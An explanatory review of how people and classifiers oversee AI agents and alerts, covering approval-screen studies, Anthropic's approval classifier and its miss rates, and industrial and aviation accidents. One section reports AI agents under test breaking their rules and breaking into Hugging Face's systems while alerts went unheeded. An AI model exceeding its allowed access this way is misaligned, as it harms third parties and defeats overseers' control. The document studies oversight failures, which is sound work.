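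The reviewers approved more often as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, from first to latest, into ten equal steps. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first step to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The rise was spread across many reviewers, with 52 per cent approving more often in the second half of their reviews and 28 per cent less often.

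Even at the end, more than half of the reviews were neither approvals nor requests for changes, so the reviewers were not simply approving everything. Their approval rate of 42 per cent was also far below the 97 per cent for permission prompts. A pull request is a finished piece of work, the reviewer's name is attached to the decision, and reviewers usually do not have to decide within seconds.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them to approve more, or they became habituated and inspected less. They favour habituation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent on average, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

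Approvals probably come with fewer comments than other reviews, which weakens that argument. Suppose that throughout the seven months approvals never carried any line comments and every other kind of review carried 1.4 on average. The average in the first step would be 1.01, as observed. The rise in approvals alone would bring it down to 0.81 by the last step, even if everybody read just as carefully. Real approvals carry some comments, so the rise in approvals explains less than the whole decline, but it could easily explain most of it. It would also produce the link between rising approval and falling comments in individual reviewers. A fairer test would compare the number of comments per approved request early and late in the period.

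The evidence about backlog is also unclear. The median time between an agent's submission and the review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records give only the total time. If backlog led to hasty approval, requests that took longer should have been approved more often, but the correlation between delay and approval was very small (0.08) and not statistically significant. However, delay is a poor measure of workload, since a request that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday even if the reviewer has no other work.

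To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues looked at reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of the agents' requests and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. By June, the rate for human requests had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. Approval rose only for the agents' requests, so general leniency or end-of-year tiredness is an unlikely cause.

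Reviewers would show the same pattern if the agents had earned their trust. The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and better code should receive more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that people who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points), and interpreted this as a change in the reviewers. It could equally mean that all three agents improved. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

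Approvals of human code may have fallen because teams handed their simple jobs to agents during the year, leaving people with the difficult ones. That would raise the approval rate for agents' work and lower it for human work, even if every reviewer kept the same standard. The typical size of the agents' requests did not change, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty.

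Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval while the date hardly did. This would be evidence against improving agents as the cause. But half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and everyone's experience grows as the date advances, so there was very little information to separate the two effects.

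Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not measure the quality of the code. Habituation or haste would be the natural explanation if faults in approved code had risen with the reviewers' experience, but if faults had stayed level while approvals rose, the reviewers would have been right to approve more. The study is therefore good evidence that people approve more of an agent's work as they see more of it, but weak evidence that they inspect it less carefully.

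### What the prompt shows

Several experiments have tested whether a better display helps people recognise a bad action when they do read the prompt. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Later the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, but the agent built it from the full invoice records. If the prompt describes only the next step, the user has no reason to refuse.

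Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on requests of this kind. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, each made 12 decisions, or 960 in all. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but stated the combined consequence in one place and linked it to the relevant log entries.

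| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all, and the gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the linked screen than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The linked screen was at least somewhat faster to use. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each screen.

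Part of the drop in approvals of unsafe requests, from 55 to 24 per cent, reflects greater caution, because people with the linked screen also refused more harmless requests. Their sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well they told unsafe requests from harmless ones, was about 1.8, compared with about 1.3 for people with the short description. If they had been only as willing to refuse as that group, they would have approved about 35 per cent of unsafe requests. So roughly 20 points of the drop come from better telling the two kinds of request apart, and 11 from refusing more requests of both kinds.

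Caution does little harm when half of the requests are unsafe, as they were in the experiment, but it could cause problems in real use. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, users of the linked screen would refuse about eight of the unsafe requests and 140 of the harmless ones. Users faced with 140 needless refusals might soon turn the prompts off. They might also become less suspicious, as baggage screeners do when weapons are rare. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command in a whole session, approved 86 per cent of these commands, while users of the plainest screen in this experiment approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the rarity of dangerous commands probably accounts for some of the gap.

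Reading the linked screen takes about 17 seconds longer than reading the short description. For the monitor in the earlier example, who receives 209 alerts a day, that adds an hour of reading, for a total of nearly two. Nobody made more than 12 decisions, apart from two for practice, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read the screen after a month. A design that demands more reading might keep its advantage, or people might learn to skim it sooner than other designs.

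A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people used the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, and often missed small errors that spoiled the result. One user ended up with the wrong order because they believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the shopping cart when the browser showed two.

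The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the steps. People found the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which emphasised the overall process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. In the last study, a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but barely changed their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old display. With only 12 people, none of these effects could be measured precisely, but the last one is worrying because confident users have no reason to check again.

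*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgement was correct. In the experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed a check, and sometimes faulty code that passed every visible check. People readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden faults while feeling sure of their judgement, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault.

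This matters for measuring oversight, because a log would show those people running tests and reading output. A louder or more varied prompt would not have helped them, because they were already alert but didn't know what to check. In interviews with 12 other people, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that users check less once an agent has done well several times, and that a visible failure makes them careful again. One said an invented reference "snapped me out of it". The interviews can't show how long the renewed care lasts, though the hospital doctors who went back to reading alerts after a mistake said the effect wore off.

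### Fewer prompts

Showing people fewer prompts should help if they stop reading because they see too many. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how products reduce the number of prompts. Some ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and others let the user grant permission once for an entire session. These methods mostly reduce interruptions by letting more actions through unchecked. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, instead limits the damage the agent can do, but only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

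Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily make people more careful with those that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

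One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight required actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excessive actions stopped |
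|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Comparing the two groups tests the cry-wolf effect. Seven of the second group's ten prompts concerned excessive actions, compared with seven of the first group's 18, so each prompt in the second group deserved more suspicion. Yet the second group refused slightly fewer of the excessive actions. People in that group may not have noticed that their prompts were more selective, since they saw only ten. Also, 18 quick decisions, which took the first group less than two and a half minutes in total, are probably too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number of prompts could not help much.

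People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because a person approved them at a prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so its members may also have differed from people in the other groups.

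Some approvals may reflect a sensible preference. In the group that decided everything, 88 per cent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for the call. Many people would be happy with an assistant who did that. But about a third of the same group let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. With their own rules in place, 59 per cent of those who saw that request approved it.

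People can also review less when a system is better at picking the cases that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

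### A classifier in place of the approver

Anthropic's new default replaces most prompts with decisions by the classifier. According to Anthropic, actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check, as do changes to files inside the user's project, which the user can usually reverse. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision biased towards blocking, then analyzes anything it flagged at more length.

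The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withheld these so that they could not influence the classifier to make a bad decision. Human approvers do see the explanations, and withholding them might help here too, since some people excused a wrong answer because the agent's process sounded reasonable.

Adding the second stage reduced false alarms but increased misses. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 per cent when the second stage was added. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

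In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks for a general tidy-up has not necessarily agreed to every deletion that the agent considers part of it. The user could correct this mistake at once, because the user knows what the request meant. Some of the 52 cases came to light because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch dangerous requests in their own work.

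If the classifier performed equally well on the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, it would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Roughly one block in six would be correct, compared with one alert in 23 for the original detector. The user would see few of these blocks, because Claude Code usually sends them back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore mostly just makes the agent try again, and it does little to reduce the user's attention to alerts.

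The classifier is harder to compare with a person in ordinary use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged, and an AI model, not a person, graded the harm.

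Tests with deliberate attacks gave mixed but mostly encouraging results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, so it had not just learned the examples. Repetition doesn't make a classifier less effective, and its detection rate in the experiment with paid testers stayed level throughout the session. But its errors can be systematic, so an attack that succeeds once may succeed against every copy of the classifier.

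Anthropic's advice depends on how carefully users would otherwise check an agent's actions. In March, it called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approved every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These positions are consistent with the experiment, which compared the classifier with typical testers, not careful ones.

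In the experiment, requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and somebody would have had to answer every prompt. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. That is 5 per cent, lower than their rate of 13.6 per cent for all the commands, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently also hard for people.

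Hossain and colleagues tested a monitoring program that traces where each file's contents came from and can answer "unknown" when records are missing. Used as a gate, it cut one agent's unauthorised actions from 52 to six in 120 test runs, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest a narrower role for the person, who would receive the unknown cases along with a statement of what is missing.

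In a separate test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, the program returned "unknown" for six of 120 harmful actions and two of 120 harmless ones. Three-quarters of the cases sent to a person would therefore have been harmful. If only ten of 10,000 daily actions were harmful, the same rates would send the person about 167 harmless cases a day and one harmful case every two days. A person who sees only the doubtful cases could still face the mostly harmless prompts that the program was supposed to remove.

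## Accident investigations in which alerts failed

Experimenters who plant harmful requests can count how many people catch them, while accident investigators reconstruct a single failure, often from a record of every signal and the minute it arrived. Investigators can therefore show how an alert failed and how much time was left in more detail than most experiments can.

### Emails that nobody had to read

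The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code for this program but missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which no longer stopped buying or selling once a customer's order was complete.

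The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes automated emails that began at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. The emails named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, an average of one every 55 seconds. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

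Anyone who had understood the first email would have had 89 minutes to fix one server. But the email was poorly worded. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so a message that Power Peg was disabled might have reassured someone who read it.

Once the market opened, the server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

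Senior staff noticed something wrong when the market opened. Knight's risk dashboard showed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but it raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

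A proper alarm before 9:30 might have prevented the loss. A later one would have helped much less, because by then people knew there was a problem and lacked a quick way to diagnose or stop it. Staff may also have become used to ignoring automated emails, but the record can be explained without that, because people tend not to read messages they haven't been asked to read.

### 711 warnings in one box

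On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London faced a warning that was impossible to miss. The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader then checked a field that showed minus 58,000,000. The basket seemed to have the intended value because a price feed had failed and the software had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price.

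A box then appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), another UK regulator, counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which stopped part of the order and which the trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest with one click. A second box gave the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

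| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:56 | The box with 711 warnings appears |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | 284 alerts about very large orders reach a monitoring desk |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position on a risk display |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk |
| About four hours later | The second team follows up, having received no reply |

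The trader dealt with both boxes in 40 seconds at most. Reading the warnings at one a second would have taken nearly 12 minutes. Nothing could reach the market until the trader clicked, so there was no deadline, and lack of time can't explain the mistake. The box let the trader approve the order easily but made the reason to refuse it hard to find. One of the warnings concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing market data it showed only that the value could not be found.

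The staff who normally watched for such alerts were on leave, and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk usually watched clients' orders. While European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause, although the 284 alerts in their own monitoring tool pointed to it. Overload, inexperience with those alerts and uncertainty about whose job it was to watch them could all have contributed.

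The second monitoring team received too few alerts to see how large the problem was, because its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filtering out repeated alerts can remove the evidence that many small alerts have one serious cause. Combining the alerts into one that gave their number and total value might have been better.

The trader found the mistake on a display that raised no alert. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising share prices, but it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. A dashboard can evidently reveal a mistake to someone who looks at it and knows what it should show.

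By the time of the cancellation, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that had entered the trading system. The episode cost the bank $48 million. The system was spreading the sales over the day, and other controls had suspended most of the orders. The slow pace meant that even a late human response was useful. But the bank's New York desk had an automatic limit on the total value of a basket, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order without anyone having to notice a problem.

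An earlier mistake at the same bank is a clearer case of alerts waiting in a queue. In May 2018, an exchange rejected two matching orders, one to buy 3.5 million shares and one to sell them. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff handled them in sequence. They dealt with the rejected purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not see the alert about the sale until after the day's closing auction. The unmatched purchase cost the bank $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

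### An alarm flood with one cause

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and only one unit kept running. According to *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government summary by Direction risques chimiques, the problem began a few hours before the explosion, when a low-level alarm led to the closure of several valves. One valve failed to reopen although the control room's display showed it as open, and several vessels overfilled.

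Operators eventually realised something was wrong and tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the flare system became overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. The accident injured 26 people, and the refinery cost about £48 million to rebuild.

In the last minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, alarms flooded the control room. The UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises displays that gave no overview of the process, and staff's attempts to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

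These findings support overload as a cause and show why accurate alarms are not enough. If one stuck valve disturbs six vessels, each with separate alarms for level, pressure, temperature and flow, it can set off 24 accurate alarms. A better detector would not remove any of them, and an operator who answered them one by one could stay busy without ever dealing with the valve. Alarms also tend to increase as an accident gets worse, with no additional operators to handle them.

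In the hours before the flood of alarms, the false valve indication was probably more damaging than the alarms, because it gave operators a reason to look for the problem elsewhere. An overview display comparing how much liquid entered and left each vessel might have revealed the blockage before the flood of alarms began. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, and engineers have since tried to turn that principle into numerical targets.

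### A warning that stopped as the danger grew

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French accident investigators, the BEA, as saying that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled.

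A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning sounded briefly, then began again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. This time it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four minutes after the continuous warning began, and the pilots had less time than that to recover.

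The stall warning stopped at about the moment the captain returned, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning relied on sensors that measured the angle of the airflow, and the aircraft's computers rejected their readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, as it now was. When the nose came down and the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it brought the stall warning back, and raising the nose could silence it. A pilot who judged each control movement by its effect on the warning would have learned to keep the nose up. The captain, who had missed the earlier minutes, returned to the cockpit just after the most important alert had stopped. According to Flying, the BEA recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

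The pilots' failure to respond is harder to explain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the crew either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast. They may also not have noticed the sound at all, like the pilots in the simulator who missed an alarm during windshear. A cockpit recording can't distinguish a pilot who doesn't notice a warning from one who silently dismisses it.

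The crew would have had reason to doubt the stall warning, because their airspeed readings had just failed and the aircraft did not directly display the angle of attack, on which the warning depends. Unlike air traffic controllers, who can compare a conflict alert with the aircraft on their screens, these pilots had no simple way to check the warning. Habituation from years of exposure is unlikely, because airline pilots rarely hear a stall warning outside training. Their attention to a continuous sound could still have faded within a minute, but the recording would not show whether they had stopped noticing the warning or did not believe it.

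### Alerts around the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report lists the alerts its staff received before and after the intrusion. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity that responders traced to a test of the agents. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed agents breaking the test's rules a month earlier.

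Another alert followed on 5 July, after a service the agents used failed. Responders took the service offline later that day, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. The report does not give the time when a person first read that alert. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not find the link to Hugging Face until the next day, a week after the intrusion ended.

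These times come from OpenAI alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident.

People received the alert of 27 June, investigated it and identified its source two weeks before the intrusion, but they underestimated what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' behaviour. A more prominent alert would not have changed that judgement, though a rule about when to stop a test might have.

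OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so they no longer have to justify stopping when they are uncertain. If both targets were met, staff would pause a test about an hour after detection instead of more than five hours after.

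OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier page also might not have prevented the breach, since a timely alert in June did not lead staff to stop the test. Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

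### What accident records can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that an alert can fail in a particular way. Flight 447, for example, showed that a stall warning can mislead a crew by going silent. Accident records are also good evidence of how much time people had to act, because computers log events to the second. That time can change abruptly. Knight had nearly an hour and a half in which to prevent any loss, and then lost millions of dollars with every minute of delay.

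Accident investigations can't show how often alerts work. Suppose people at one company receive 1,000 alerts about real dangers in a year and act on 998 in time, while people at another receive four and act on two. Each company has two accidents, and the investigators may write much the same reports about both. Someone who read only those reports would think the alerts equally unreliable, although staff failed to act in time on 0.2 per cent of alerts at the first company and half of them at the second.

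Features that accidents share can also mislead, because successful responses to alerts rarely get a public report. OpenAI's three alerts all came on a Saturday or Sunday, the Milford Haven explosion happened on a Sunday, and Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday. Thin staffing is a plausible cause, and regulators documented the handover at Citigroup. But finding out whether alerts fail more often at weekends would require counting the weekend alerts that people handled well.

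Investigators also know which signal mattered, so the 97 emails at Knight look like an obvious warning in a report on the disaster. If staff had received 5,000 automated emails that morning, those 97 would have made up about 2 per cent. The purpose of an investigation can also affect its emphasis. Financial regulators have to establish whether a firm broke rules about its controls, so they concentrate more on missing limits and procedures than on what a trader saw or thought. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so the two sides did not contest them at trial.

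None of these accidents establishes that people had become habituated to the alerts. To establish that, an investigator would need to know how the same people responded to the same signal when it was new. Citigroup's trader acted as someone would after years of clicking through such boxes every day, but a newcomer who trusted the figure in the field they had just checked would have done the same.

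Companies could often find out whether traders' responses to warnings change over time, because trading software can record when a warning appears and when somebody overrides it. If traders took 30 seconds to override a warning in their first month and three seconds a year later, their response would clearly have changed, although the times alone would not show why.

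## Trials of ways to keep alerts effective

Accident reports usually end with recommendations, such as fewer alarms or clearer priorities. Testing a recommendation requires trying it and measuring whether people respond better afterwards. Most trials have measured the number of alerts instead, because that is easier. Switching off the detector would reduce that number to zero, so a lower count is useful only if people then catch more of the real problems or catch them sooner.

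### Fewer alarms on hospital wards

Boston Medical Center ran the best-known project of this kind, which Whalen and colleagues described in 2014. According to *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff on a cardiac unit widened the default limits for heart-rate alarms and raised them from "warning" to "crisis" status. They also added a sound for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and adjusted limits for individual patients. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967, or from one every seven seconds across the unit to about one a minute.

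The hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes. This is only mildly reassuring, because harm from a missed alarm is rare enough that a short project could easily record none even if the wider limits had doubled the risk. The hospital's director of clinical engineering says in PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff also responded more to the remaining alarms, but he gives no response times. If he is right, the crisis status may be part of the reason, since the unit made heart-rate alarms more prominent at the same time as it made them rarer.

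A smaller reduction had less effect. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, an intensive care unit changed its default settings and trained its nurses, and the targeted alarms fell by 24 per cent. Neither the nurses' attitudes to alarms nor their alarm fatigue improved. A nurse who hears 76 alarms in a shift instead of 100 might not notice the difference. However, the project relied on what nurses reported, so their responses to alarms could have changed without their saying so.

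The usual ways to reduce alarms are to change the threshold or add a delay. With a 15-second delay, a patient whose oxygen level dips for 12 seconds sets off no alarm. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* calculated from stored readings that lowering the oxygen threshold from 90 to 88 per cent and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds would have removed 62 per cent of the alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that similar changes could remove up to 97 per cent of the unit's slow-heartbeat alarms, but called its figures hypothetical maximums and the safety of the new limits debatable.

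Neither calculation included nurses' actual responses to alarms. A longer delay also leaves less time to respond to every real emergency. Ten more seconds matter for alarms that nurses already answer in under a minute, but hardly matter if the nurse takes eight minutes to arrive.

Changing the settings for everyone may be unnecessary, because a few patients cause most of the alarms. In the oxygen study, 10 per cent of patients produced more than half of the alarms at every setting. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* cites similar figures for children's wards, where 9 to 25 per cent of patients account for most alarms. It describes a cluster-randomised trial of using staff safety meetings to reduce alarms. Such a trial randomly assigns whole groups rather than individual patients. This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but the trial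 still targets the number of alarms. Cleveland Clinic's *A bundled approach to reducing nuisance telemetry alarms* has the same target, and compares a 34-bed unit that received a package of changes with another that did not.

Some projects have measured more than the number of alarms. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* tested new alarm limits, delays and sensors, and also recorded how much of the time babies' oxygen levels stayed within the target range, which is a sensible way to check whether reducing alarms makes a ward less safe. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* sorted alarms into true and false before and after 60 intensive care nurses received a manual. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of true ones rose from about 20 to 50 per cent, which should make each alarm more worth answering. But true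 alarms nearly doubled over the same period, so something besides the manual had probably changed, perhaps the patients.

Johns Hopkins Hospital came closest to measuring how staff responded to alarms. Relias Media's *Bedside alarms reduced up to 74% in some units* reports that the hospital sent high-priority alarms to pagers. Alarms were 23 per cent shorter on a unit where every nurse carried a pager, and 13 per cent shorter on a unit where only the charge nurse did. An alarm can also stop because the patient recovers unaided, and the two units may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits what junior doctors said about alerts sent to a whole team, where each member can leave the alert to somebody else. Telling one particular person about an alarm may help even if the number of alarms stays the same.

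### Alarm targets in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have gone further than hospitals by setting numerical targets for alarm rates. The targets go back to a survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, described in *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998). The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) based its guide, EEMUA 191, largely on that work. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) gives the guide's two main targets for one operator: on average fewer than one alarm every ten minutes, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a plant upset. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the American standard ISA-18.2 similarly allows one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten minutes.

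Some experienced engineers called the EEMUA targets unrealistic, so a consortium of operating companies and suppliers checked them against 37 operator consoles. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reported the results for refineries and petrochemical plants. According to Control Global's summary in *ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*, plants can achieve the target average rates, but most did not, and some exceeded them by a factor of ten or more. At ten times the target rate, an operator receives 720 alarms in a 12-hour shift instead of 72.

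Researchers have also measured how people respond to alarms to test whether the alarm-rate targets are right. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which more than 30 students learned to run a simulated pipeline. The researchers timed how long the students took to acknowledge an alarm and to start correcting the problem, and checked whether they took the right action. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* reports that performance at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from performance at all the lower rates. The paper recommends no more than one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by category.

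Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, followed this up with 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. In a thesis on the experiment, Buddaraju (2011) found that response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. Professionals may cope with more alarms than students can. But none of the operators worked at fewer than 15 alarms per ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether they were already slower at 15 than they would have been at five.

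These results support the limit for upsets much better than the limit for normal operation. In the students' experiment, performance dropped somewhere between ten and 20 alarms per ten minutes, at least ten times the EEMUA average. A lower everyday rate may still be wise, because operators have other work to do and hear these alarms for years. The rate targets address overload, but their effect on habituation is untested. Nobody has shown that an operator who has spent five years at one alarm per ten minutes responds better than one who has spent five years at four.

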